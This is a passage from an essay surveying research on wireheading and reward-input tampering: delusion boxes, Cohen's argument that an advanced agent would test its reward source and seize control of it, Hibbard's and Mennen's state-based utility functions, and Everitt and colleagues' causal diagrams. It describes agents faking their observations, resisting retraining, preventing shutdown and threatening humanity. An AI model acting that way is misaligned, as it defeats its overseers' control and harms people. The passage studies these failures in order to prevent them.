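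These results are about prediction, and Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss delusion boxes. The delusion box problem doesn't depend on the results, because AIXI can treat the box as part of an ordinary environment. An agent that fully understood its place in the world would still use the box if its utility were the reward it received. However, Ring and Orseau's survival result does require an agent that accounts for changes to its own program.

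### Reward maximisers and observation-utility maximisers

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that reinforcement learning can define only agents that try to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. These reward maximisers get their reward from outside and try to bring about futures in which it is high. Dewey contrasts them with what he calls observation-utility maximisers, which have a built-in utility function U and use it to compare the futures they could bring about.

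The apricot machine's reward comes from an observer's button. If the machine is a reward maximiser, it has reason to gain control of the button. If the designers instead give it a function U that awards a point for each apricot in its camera image, it has no use for the button, because U doesn't depend on the button. It also has no reason to replace U with a function that gives every future the maximum score. It would judge that plan by its present U, and the plan would probably lead to fewer images of apricots.

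This protection depends on how the designers write the planning rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build agents with one of two faulty value functions. For instance, if an agent scored each future by the utility function it would have at the time, it would have a strong incentive to adopt one that was easy to satisfy.

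An observation-utility maximiser isn't a reward maximiser in Dewey's sense, even if we call U its reward, because the agent doesn't receive U from the environment. A reward in Dewey's sense is part of what the environment sends to the agent, so the agent may be able to intercept it.

Building U into an agent does not by itself stop the agent from using the delusion box. If U counts only apricots in the camera image, the agent can satisfy it with faked images or a photograph in front of the lens. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, for example, has a built-in goal and still uses the delusion box.

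Dewey's term is misleading because U takes the whole history of actions and observations, and functions of observations alone are a special case. The history includes the agent's instructions to the box, so a utility function could award no points for apricots seen while the agent was altering the images, provided the designers could specify which actions count as altering them. Hibbard proposes defining utility over the states of a world model that the agent infers from its history. Dewey proposes value learners, which start out uncertain about the right utility function and learn about it from whatever the designers specify as evidence.

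### How an agent might discover that it can tamper

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already thinks there is probably a delusion box. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out by experiment that it can control its reward. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

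Cohen imagines a magical meter that shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the meter, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera reads. Cohen borrowed both terms from the philosophical debate about what perceptions represent.

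The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the meter shows 0.4. If it gets a reward of 1, the distal hypothesis is false. From then on, the best way to maximise reward is to control the camera's input, whatever the meter shows. So even if the meter perfectly measures how good the world is, the agent can end up with no reason to improve the world.

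The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would secure its control of the reward, even against human opposition.
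6. An agent sufficiently more capable than its opponents will probably beat them if it is possible to win.

The argument that the agent will want to tamper depends most on the third assumption, and Cohen accepts that this assumption can fail. He thinks that for a chess program, "I get reward for winning" would be a much simpler explanation than one involving planet Earth, a computer and people watching the game. The program would then never test the more complex explanation, which would be hard to test with pawn moves anyway.

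The further ahead the agent plans, the more plausible the distal hypothesis has to be to keep the agent from testing the proximal one. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis probability q, has n steps left, and would gain 0.5 reward per step by tampering if that hypothesis is true. If a conclusive test means giving up 1 unit of reward, the test is worth running when q · n · 0.5 is greater than 1. Under AIXI's rule for weighing programs, a proximal hypothesis that takes 10 more bits to state than the distal one starts out about a thousand times less likely.

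| Extra bits in the proximal hypothesis | q, roughly | Expected gain over 100 steps | Expected gain over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.000000001 | 0.00000005 | 0.000005 |

With 10 extra bits, the test is worth running if the agent's horizon is 10,000 steps, but not if it is 100. With 30 extra bits, even 10,000 steps is far too short. So the two hypotheses don't have to be nearly equal in plausibility, as long as the agent cares about a long enough future. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may never run the test, which is why Cohen suggests short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem.

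The agent's task determines which row applies. Cohen points out that an agent working in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to what it must already represent. That seems right for a general-purpose agent but not for a chess program. One of the interviewers asked whether people could train the agent by holding up the paper themselves and signalling that the number didn't count. Cohen answered that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees unless someone gives the signal. He allowed that enough measures like this might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like people to study whether they could work.

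The last two assumptions turn a preference for tampering into a danger to humanity. Cohen reasons that people would switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so it would tamper only if it could also stop them. It would then keep using resources to protect its reward further, for example against comets. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent could satisfy the first four assumptions and still behave well because it could not stop people from switching it off. Good behaviour by a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that it cares about the meter.

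### Whether training with reward produces an agent that wants it

These arguments all concern agents that choose actions for their expected reward or some other utility. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that training a system with reward needn't produce an agent that wants reward. In the methods he discusses, reward changes the system so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

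Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes it. If it now cares about putting rubbish away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead. The same reasoning keeps Dewey's apricot machine from replacing U.

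A natural reply is that training should produce systems that pursue reward, because it selects systems that get a lot of it. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things just as much as getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care about it above all else. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and depends only on what has happened, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could also test a system on imagined situations. For example, evolution has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, which such an algorithm could simulate in advance.

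Turner's objection doesn't apply to AIXI. He grants that AIXI is explicitly a reward maximiser and would wirehead unless its reward were constant. He thinks this has no practical relevance, because he knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI in the limit. The objection also doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's four agents, whose utility functions are part of their definitions, or to any system programmed to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

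The objection does apply to systems that get their goals from training. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system directly towards rewarded actions without using a model of the world to plan. He thinks the main lessons extend to methods that use such a model, but that the details will affect what the system comes to value. If Cohen's advanced agent is supposed to emerge from policy-gradient training, his argument also needs the premise that this training will make the agent care about reward.

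Cohen offers two reasons to think it would. The first is that no system could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to. This is doubtful where reward and success always go together, since a program that cares only about winning at chess will also collect the reward for winning. Cohen would describe that program as believing that reward comes from winning, and he says this is equivalent to wanting to win. But the two descriptions imply different behavior if the program learns that it can get the reward without winning, which is the situation the delusion box represents.

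Cohen's second reason is better. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another can't rely on a fixed goal. It has to treat some observation, such as the score, as information about what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. But an agent can treat the score as evidence about its goal without having the score as its goal. Such an agent gains nothing by faking the score, because it would learn nothing about the game from a score it knew it had faked. Cohen's conclusion follows only if the agent ends up valuing the score itself.

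Turner also describes how training could produce a reward optimiser. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others. He expects such thoughts to be rare at first, so reward would become at most a secondary motive. This expectation is less well supported for language models, which are trained on some text about reward before they are trained with reward, and so may already represent the idea. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. Researchers have since begun to test trained models for wireheading directly.

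## Utility defined over inferred states of the world

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker uses the delusion box because its utility is a number that the box can change. In reply, Hibbard designed agents whose utility depends on the state of the world, as far as they can infer it from their actions and observations. He started from his own motives. When he watches a film, what he sees changes only his model of a make-believe world, and he still cares about his dogs as they are in his model of the real world.

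Ideally, Hibbard writes, an agent would compute its utility from the actual state of its environment. Since the agent has no direct access to that state, he divides the computation into two steps:

1. The agent infers a model q of the environment from its history h. The model is a program with hidden internal states that produces observations in response to actions.
2. The agent works out how probable each sequence of hidden states is, given the history, and averages the utilities of these sequences.

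For the first step, the agent picks the program with the highest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q). Here P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce this history, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The second step is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences z of hidden states. Like the expected utility of an action, u(h) is an average weighted by probability.

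Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments still apply to an agent that models the world with a single program, as his does, if its utility depends only on observations. The important difference is that his agent's utility function, u_q, takes the model's hidden states as input.

The designers can't write u_q in advance because they don't know what variables the agent's model will contain. Instead, they write a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent looks for the part of its model that matches it. Until the agent has a good model, a separate training utility function motivates it to learn about its environment.

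### A variable the agent cannot see

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, s, r and v, each either true (1) or false (0). At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 if not, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.

The agent can't affect any of these variables. It gets readings of s and v but not of r, and it has a simple delusion box, which replaces both readings with whatever values it likes. At each step it also makes a guess. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 if it doesn't. As long as s follows its usual rule, the variables normally go through a cycle of seven steps:

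| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (observed) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v (observed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can infer a hidden variable because its readings are the same at steps 1 and 4 but different readings follow. It can also discover that the world is distinct from its readings, because if it fakes them for a few steps and then stops, the true readings usually resume at the point in the cycle they would have reached anyway. Hibbard argues that, after enough training, the agent will very probably learn the correct rules because they are the shortest ones that fit, though he admits that a run of coincidences could mislead it.

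With its sensors intact, the agent can always guess correctly, because r equals the previous value of s, which it has just seen. If it uses the box, it has to predict s from older readings, and its errors accumulate. Hibbard's rules imply the following chances of a correct guess:

| Steps since the last true reading of s that the agent needed | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
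| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.51 |

The delusion box can make the agent see anything, but a fake reading never makes a wrong guess correct. Hibbard proves that the agent won't use the box once it has this model.

In his second example, the agent can observe the variable that its utility depends on. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. With true readings, it can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. An agent that got utility for matching the *reading* could choose its action first and then set the reading to match.

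| What the agent gets utility for matching | Average with true readings | Average with faked readings |
|---|---|---|
| The variable | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The reading | 0.875 | 1 |

### Why faking a reading does not raise the estimate

In both examples, the agent leaves its sensors alone because it needs accurate information to make good choices, but that reason doesn't always apply. Suppose Daniel has done all he can for his sister, and none of his decisions depend on how she is. Accurate news is then no use to him, but if he wants only her recovery, he still has no reason to rig the ward's messages. He would remember the trick and discount the messages, as with his friend's guaranteed good news.

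The general version of this argument uses the law of total expectation, a basic theorem of probability. It implies that the average of the estimates an agent expects to have after an observation is equal to the estimate it has before. Let U be the utility of the true state, h the history, a an action and o the next observation. Then

E[U | h, a] = Σₒ P(o | h, a) · E[U | h, a, o].

This follows from the definition of E[U | h, a, o] as Σₛ u(s) · P(s | h, a, o). Multiplying by P(o | h, a) gives Σₛ u(s) · P(s, o | h, a), where P(s, o | h, a) is the probability of both that state and that observation. Summing over all observations gives Σₛ u(s) · P(s | h, a), which is E[U | h, a].

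If an action changes the reading but not the state, E[U | h, a] is the same as if the agent had left its sensors alone. The average of its later estimates is also the same, so faking a reading can't raise it. For example, if Daniel's sister has a 0.6 chance of recovery, his later estimates of that chance will average 0.6 whether he lets the ward report truthfully or asks his friend to replace half or all of the bad reports with good ones.

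| Reports that the friend falsifies | Chance of a good message | Daniel's belief after a good message | His belief after a bad message | His average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Half of the bad ones | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |
| All of the bad ones | 1 | 0.6 | No bad messages | 0.6 |

This argument is more general than Hibbard's examples, but it holds only if the agent takes its own actions into account when it interprets an observation. If Daniel forgot about his arrangement with his friend, the message would fool him. Hibbard makes a related point when he insists that utility depend on actions as well as observations. Without a record of its actions, his agent couldn't allow for having blinded itself.

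The agent must also interpret observations with the same probabilities it used to predict them. The imaginary drug that makes Daniel certain of his sister's recovery breaks this condition, because it changes his belief without giving him evidence. Hibbard's design could break it too, because his agent keeps only the most probable program. If a new observation makes the agent switch programs, the average of its possible later estimates may not equal its earlier estimate. His examples avoid this problem because the agent has settled on a model by the time it starts to pursue its real goal.

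The argument applies only to utilities that average over states. Suppose Daniel got a point whenever his belief in her recovery rose above 0.7. With truthful messages, his chance of the point would be 0.6. If his friend falsified half of the bad reports, his chance would rise to 0.8, because a good message would still raise his belief to 0.75. He would therefore have a reason to tamper even though he understood what his friend was doing.

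Even where all these conditions hold, the argument shows only that an agent gains nothing by faking a reading, not that it loses anything. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on further observations. It would then be indifferent between true and fake readings, and could stop looking just to save a little effort. If its model were wrong, it would have no way to find out.

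### What the designers have to get right

Hibbard acknowledges that his two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents avoids delusion. He also says that his approach can't work in every environment, because the designers have to know something about the environment beforehand. In chess, they know everything and can program the model themselves, and in the physical world they know enough to describe the things they care about. If they know nothing, they can't define a model-based utility function. But he says other approaches face the same difficulty, since even a designer who relies on a reward signal must assume that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do.

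A description can fail to identify a single part of the agent's model. "The environment variable that is not observed" works in the first example because the model has exactly one such variable. If it had two, or none, the agent would fail or have to keep searching. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests descriptions that include names, photographs and recordings, and he assumes that some algorithm can match them to parts of the model. This is a large assumption, especially because the designers' concepts may not correspond to anything the agent has learned.

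The model can also be wrong about the facts. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He considers this a much simpler kind of failure than wireheading. It is also a different kind, because better information would have prevented it but would not stop a reward-seeker from using the delusion box.

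Because the agent learns its model from its whole history, new evidence can change its view of the past. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), explains that the utility function therefore has to take the entire history as input at every step. If Daniel learns on Friday that Thursday's message was meant for another family, he should lower his estimates of how things were on Thursday and how they are now. An agent that had just recorded a point for Thursday's message would have no reason to do so.

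### Utility over whole programs

Contributors to LessWrong, an online discussion forum, worked out a more ambitious version of the idea for AIXI. Heinisch first replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over complete histories of actions and observations in *Universal agents and utility functions*. A commenter asked how an agent with only sensory data could tell real utility from apparent utility. Alex Mennen objected in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* that the new function still depended only on what the agent could see. The function could penalise actions that looked like wireheading, but the agent would exploit any gap in the list of penalties.

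Mennen's solution uses the fact that AIXI already considers every program that could be producing its observations. A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in the world, including what the agent never sees. Mennen therefore defines utility as U(q, y), where q is the program and y is the agent's sequence of actions. The agent compares plans by adding up

2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(q, y)

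over the programs that fit its observations, where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Unlike Hibbard's agent, it doesn't have to settle on one program.

Suppose two programs, 10 and 12 bits long, both predict that Daniel will receive the same messages with good news about his sister. In the shorter one, she recovers and the ward reports it. In the longer one, she is still ill and a filter on his phone rewrites the ward's messages. Their relative probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. U can differ between the programs even though the messages are the same, so if it is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the expected utility is 0.8.

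Mennen claimed that with this formula "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". If U is right, the argument from total expectation supports this claim for tampering that changes only observations. But Heinisch replied that someone still has to specify which programs contain delusion boxes. Mennen answered that AIXI would consider both a program and another that merely mimics its messages. This is correct about the agent's beliefs, but the designers would still need a U that could distinguish the sister's recovery from an imitation of it in any program.

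In a follow-up, *Save the princess*, Heinisch proved that the two kinds of utility function can express the same preferences. In the example, a history-based function can give the good messages a utility of 0.8, the average over the two programs, and the agent will make the same choices. So Mennen's function doesn't make new behaviour possible, though it may be easier for designers to write, because they can evaluate each possible world directly. It is also easier to approximate, because turning it into a history-based function involves dividing by a quantity that no program can compute.

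Heinisch also proved that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box, but her proof assumes that the designers have identified every program in which an action would build one and have given that action no utility in that program. As an example of what could go wrong, she describes designers who want their agent to save a damsel in distress but end up with one that saves a princess by playing Super Mario.

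Even a perfect U might not be enough. A commenter on *Save the princess* pointed out that if the real world is at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's programs will simulate it exactly. U will then evaluate approximations that the agent selected because they predict its observations well. These approximations may be wrong about everything else, including whether there is a hospital behind the messages Daniel reads.

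Mennen's claim also depends on the assumption that AIXI stands outside the world, where nothing can overwrite its policy. Heinisch concluded that any real version of the agent would run on hardware that it or someone else could tamper with. Orseau and Ring made the most thorough attempt to remove this assumption, by treating the agent as just a collection of bits in the world's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Under strong assumptions, then, Mennen's formula removes the incentive to fake observations, but it doesn't make wireheading impossible for a machine that someone could build.

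Mennen found a separate problem with agents that live forever. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/n if it first presses a button at step n, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so the agent never presses the button and gets 0. Mennen avoids this by requiring utility to be continuous, meaning that if a series of plans gets closer to some plan, their utilities must approach that plan's utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also assumes continuity and proves that an optimal policy then exists. The paper treats Mennen's and Hibbard's proposals as special cases of its own history-based functions.

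### Diamonds taped to the lens

Mennen and Heinisch studied an ideal agent. Everitt and colleagues analyse ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a reward function computes a number from the agent's observations. They distinguish tampering with the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting its code, from tampering with its input. A self-driving car would tamper with the input if it exploited a bug that made its GPS show it at the destination, instead of driving there.

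Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds, which the agent can push around. The agent's designers want it to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One square in the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay there as the agent moves. Adding a fifth fake removes them all.

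The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Pushing the one real diamond there would earn less.

To generalise from this example, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable, meaning a reason to influence it to get reward, only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's actions through that variable to the reward. In the grid, one path goes from the agent's action to the way its camera represents the world, then to the observation, and then to the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude, in Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs.

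The claim includes "may" because a diagram can only rule such goals out. A path shows that one thing could affect another, but the effect might be zero or not worth the effort of producing. In the grid, the fake diamonds also block the agent's view, which it may need to navigate. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could tamper with that camera without losing any information, so its incentive to tamper would be stronger.

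### Beliefs as the input to the reward

Besides a reward based on the whole history, Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that takes the agent's belief state as its input, a solution they credit to Hibbard. Observations then affect the reward only as evidence about the state of the world. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens can see a diamond in the goal area and still believe that the real diamond is where the agent left it.

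A reward function defined over an agent's belief state can fail when the agent's model is retrained, because a belief state is a list of numbers and different models can use different lists for the same belief. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that a diamond is in the goal area. Its present model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1), with the first number for "in" and the second for "out". A retrained model might reverse the order and give (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, it drops from 0.9 to 0.1 although nothing has happened to the diamond. From then on, the agent would get more reward by keeping diamonds out of the goal area.

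The agent's response to this depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues consider two designs, and in both they assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

An agent with the first design accounts for how its later choices will depend on its later model. Before the retraining, it can foresee that it will start moving diamonds the wrong way, which is bad by its present standard. According to Claim 8, it may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. This protects the model from tampering, but it could also lead the agent to resist retraining that would make its predictions more accurate. If the reward function weren't fixed, the agent could instead accept the new model and change the reward function to match.

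The second design plans as if it will always use its present model. According to Claim 9, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model, because in its diagram no path leads from its actions through a future model to the reward it tries to maximise. It neither resists retraining nor tries to bring it about. It also does nothing to prevent accidents, so if an update reverses the two numbers and nobody corrects the reward function, the agent will start keeping diamonds out of the goal area.

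Privacy is a stronger condition than it may seem, because people who want to supervise an agent are likely to inspect its beliefs and act on what they find. The model would then affect the world directly, and the agent could have a reason to change it in order to influence those people.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the agent has completed its task. If the function misclassifies some belief states, the agent may seek those states. Correct classification isn't always enough either, as the point for beliefs above 0.7 showed. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function can be designed to give reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, and this would also limit the benefit of tampering. If Daniel's belief starts at 0.6, the law of total expectation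 implies that no scheme for rigging the messages can give him more than a 0.6/c chance of reaching a belief of c. For c = 0.7 the limit is about 0.86, compared with 0.6 for truthful messages. For c = 0.99 it is about 0.61, so he would gain almost nothing by rigging them.

The belief state must also contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds only if they could affect what the agent sees later. In the grid they can, because the view starts out clear and the agent can always clear it again. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the real diamonds would not affect any future observation, so this training would not encourage the model to represent them.

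Everitt and colleagues derive their claims from diagrams and leave experiments to later work. A reward function of this kind would also need access to a belief state, which many learned models don't provide. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for language-model agents that keeps an explicit belief about the hidden state and lets the part of the system that chooses actions query it. A reward function could in principle use the same belief.

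*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies a similar idea to care for another person. In its small formal model, the measure of success depends on the recipient's actual state, and the paper also covers cases where a report about that state is false or an observation is hidden. The model gives a rule for preserving care once the agent has judged who needs help and what its actions would do. It is not yet known whether a large language model forms such judgements internally.

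## What histories of observation can and cannot capture

Hibbard defined utility over hidden states, but his agent still infers those states from its history of actions and observations. A small example shows that a utility function defined directly over these histories can lead to the same choices, but one defined over observations alone cannot.

A machine looks after a diamond in a vault and will receive one camera image tomorrow morning. It can either guard the vault or tape a picture of the diamond over the camera lens. If it guards the vault, the diamond stays there with probability 0.9, and the image shows the diamond only if it is there. If it tapes the picture over the lens, the image always shows a diamond, but the vault is unguarded and the diamond stays there with probability 0.5.

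| Option | Chance that the diamond is there | Chance that the image shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the lens with a picture | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the machine's utility is 1 when the image shows a diamond and 0 otherwise, it prefers the picture, which has an expected utility of 1.0, to guarding, which has 0.9. It prefers guarding if its utility is instead 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, because guarding then has an expected utility of 0.9 and the picture has 0.5.

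Changing the numbers in the observation-based function doesn't help. Let x be the utility of an image that shows the diamond and y the utility of one that doesn't. Guarding is worth 0.9x + 0.1y, and the picture is worth x. Guarding is better only if

0.9x + 0.1y > x, which simplifies to y > x.

An observation-based function therefore favours guarding only if it ranks "not shown" above "shown", and then only because guarding sometimes fails. Suppose the machine could also leave the vault open, with a truthful camera and a 0.2 chance that the diamond survives. This option is worth 0.2x + 0.8y, which is more than guarding is worth whenever y > x, so no function of the image alone ranks guarding first among the three options.

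Everitt and colleagues point out that a camera with a picture in front of it still works, since it shows whatever is in front of it. The picture changes how the image relates to the diamond, but not how it relates to the full state of the world. They therefore define tampering with a reward function's input in terms of the features that matter for the task, which means that designers have to know what they care about before they can say what counts as tampering.

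A wiser judge of images would have the same problem. In *against rewards over observations*, Turner imagines a reward equal to the rating that an idealised, moral person would give each camera image after long reflection. Even this person couldn't tell a real image of people dying from a perfectly photoshopped one. Turner no longer endorses the essay, because it treats reward functions as specifying a trained system's goals. But its point about missing information still applies to the machine in the vault, which maximises its utility by definition. Turner adds that the behaviour a function of images encourages depends on the options available. If the machine had no picture and no other way to fake the image, the observation-based function would lead it to guard the diamond.

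### Adding the action to the input

A history-based function can give the same image a different utility depending on what the machine did beforehand.

| History | Chance that the diamond is there | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded, image shows the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Guarded, image doesn't show it | 0 | 0 |
| Covered the lens, image shows the diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Guarding is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and the picture is worth 0.5. These are the values the state-based function gave, so the machine guards the diamond.

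The same method works for any state-based utility U. Define the utility of each complete history as the expected value of U given that history, u(h) = E[U | h]. For any plan π, which is a rule for choosing each action from the history so far,

Σₕ P(h | π) · E[U | h] = E[U | π].

The left side is the plan's expected utility under the history-based function, and the right side is its expected utility under the state-based one. They are equal by the law of total expectation, so both functions rank all plans the same way. Heinisch's proof about AIXI is one case of this. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an optimal policy for their belief-based reward is also optimal for the original problem.

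The equation assumes that the machine's prior probabilities are fixed, that its actions depend on the state only through its history, and that this history includes its actions. But if the image revealed the picture, perhaps through a visible strip of tape, a function of images alone would be enough.

The equivalence holds in only one direction. Suppose the machine's history-based function gives 1 to every history in which the image shows a diamond. Let p be the utility of the diamond being there and q the utility of its being gone. A utility function that depends only on the diamond's state ranks the picture higher only if 0.5p + 0.5q > 0.9p + 0.1q, which requires q > p. So the machine acts here as if it preferred the diamond gone, and no preference for keeping the diamond could explain its choice.

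A utility function over histories can therefore express either kind of preference. Wanting the diamond differs sharply from wanting the image, but state-based utility does not differ sharply from history-based utility. If we know only that an agent has a history-based utility function, we can't tell whether it cares about the world or about its camera image. We would have to check whether it values an image less when it has covered the lens.

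### A reward for following instructions

Everitt and colleagues use this flexibility in their Claim 7, which says that if some deterministic policy reliably performs a task, a history-based reward function exists that avoids the problem of input tampering. A full history includes every action the agent took, so the function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, such a function would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping, and would give no reward for fake diamonds.

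Everitt and colleagues concede that this is of little practical use, because anyone who could write the reward function could more easily program the policy directly. Designers usually want a function that detects when a task is complete, so that the agent can look for a good way to complete it. The claim also assumes that a reliable policy exists, which in an uncertain environment usually requires observations that carry some information about the task. And a history-based function can't generally stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original has no effect once it is replaced.

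Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, points out that if rewards can depend on the history, any policy is optimal for some reward function, whatever the agent's prior. For example, a machine that opened and closed the vault door all day would be maximising a function that rewarded doing so. Kosoy therefore thinks that rewards depending only on the state of the environment are a better model of goal-directed behaviour. This is a reason to distinguish the two kinds of function even though histories can represent both. We can predict what the machine will do when it gets a new lock or a second camera if we know that it wants the diamond to be there, but not if we know only that it maximises some function of its history.

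A state-based function is also much shorter, because it needs only two numbers to express the machine's preference about the diamond. With two actions and two possible images a day, there are 4³⁰ possible histories after 30 days, or more than a billion billion. Each history needs its own utility unless a rule computes them, and the obvious rule is to calculate the probability that the diamond is there.

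### When the model changes

The utility of 0.5 for covering the lens comes from an estimate of how often an unguarded diamond survives. Suppose this estimate is wrong because thieves have been using the camera's feed to plan the theft. Covering the lens would stop them, and the diamond would survive with probability 0.95.

If the machine learns this from a police report and its prior allowed for the possibility, it chooses correctly. The report becomes part of its history, and E[U | h] is 0.95 for a history in which the machine reads the report and then covers the lens. The machine chooses wrongly if someone replaces its predictive model with a better one but leaves its table of utilities unchanged. The table still gives 0.5 for covering the lens, so the machine guards the vault. A machine with a state-based utility function and the new model would correctly cover the lens, because that scores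 0.95 and guarding the vault scores 0.9. If nobody corrects the model, both kinds of machine make the same mistake, because the equivalence guarantees only that they make the same choices.

A different problem arises when the machine's set of hypotheses changes. Suppose its first model included only two possibilities, a diamond in the vault or an empty vault, and its new model adds a glass replica. The history-based table still applies, since the actions and images are the same as before, but it gives full utility to a truthful image of the replica. The state-based function can't be applied until someone decides which of the new states count as having the diamond. That decision is easy here because a replica clearly isn't a diamond. De Blanc, whose 2011 work Kosoy cites, calls such changes ontological crises.

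### Choosing without finding out

A natural objection is that an agent cannot maximise something it never observes. The commenter who questioned Heinisch's first proposal raised a form of this objection. On this view, the machine in the vault can pursue only images or estimates.

But a person can choose well without learning the outcome. For example, a woman might want to pay to have her name etched on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. Once the craft has gone, she will never learn whether the plaque was on board. Two companies offer the service, and both send the same certificate. The careful one charges $300 and attaches the plaque 95% of the time, while the careless one charges $100 and attaches it half the time. Having her name on board is worth $1,000 to her.

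| What she wants | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Her name on the spacecraft | 0.95 × $1,000 − $300 = $650 | 0.5 × $1,000 − $100 = $400 |
| The certificate, if that is worth $1,000 to her | $1,000 − $300 = $700 | $1,000 − $100 = $900 |

If she wants her name on the spacecraft, she should pay the careful company the extra $200, which would make no sense if she wanted only the certificate, since the two certificates are identical. Her choice depends on how likely each company is to attach the plaque, which she can learn about beforehand from its staff, its contracts or inspections of earlier plaques. Like Daniel, she uses an estimate to choose, but the estimate is not what she wants.

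The objection is stronger for things that a person can neither observe nor influence. Suppose the woman also cares about the happiness of strangers in a distant city, and nothing she does affects them. Write her utility as V + W, where V covers everything she can influence and W is the strangers' happiness. Her expected utility for an action a is

E[V | a] + E[W | a],

and E[W | a] is the same for every action. It adds the same amount to each option, so it never changes which is best. Someone who didn't care about the strangers at all would make exactly the same choices.

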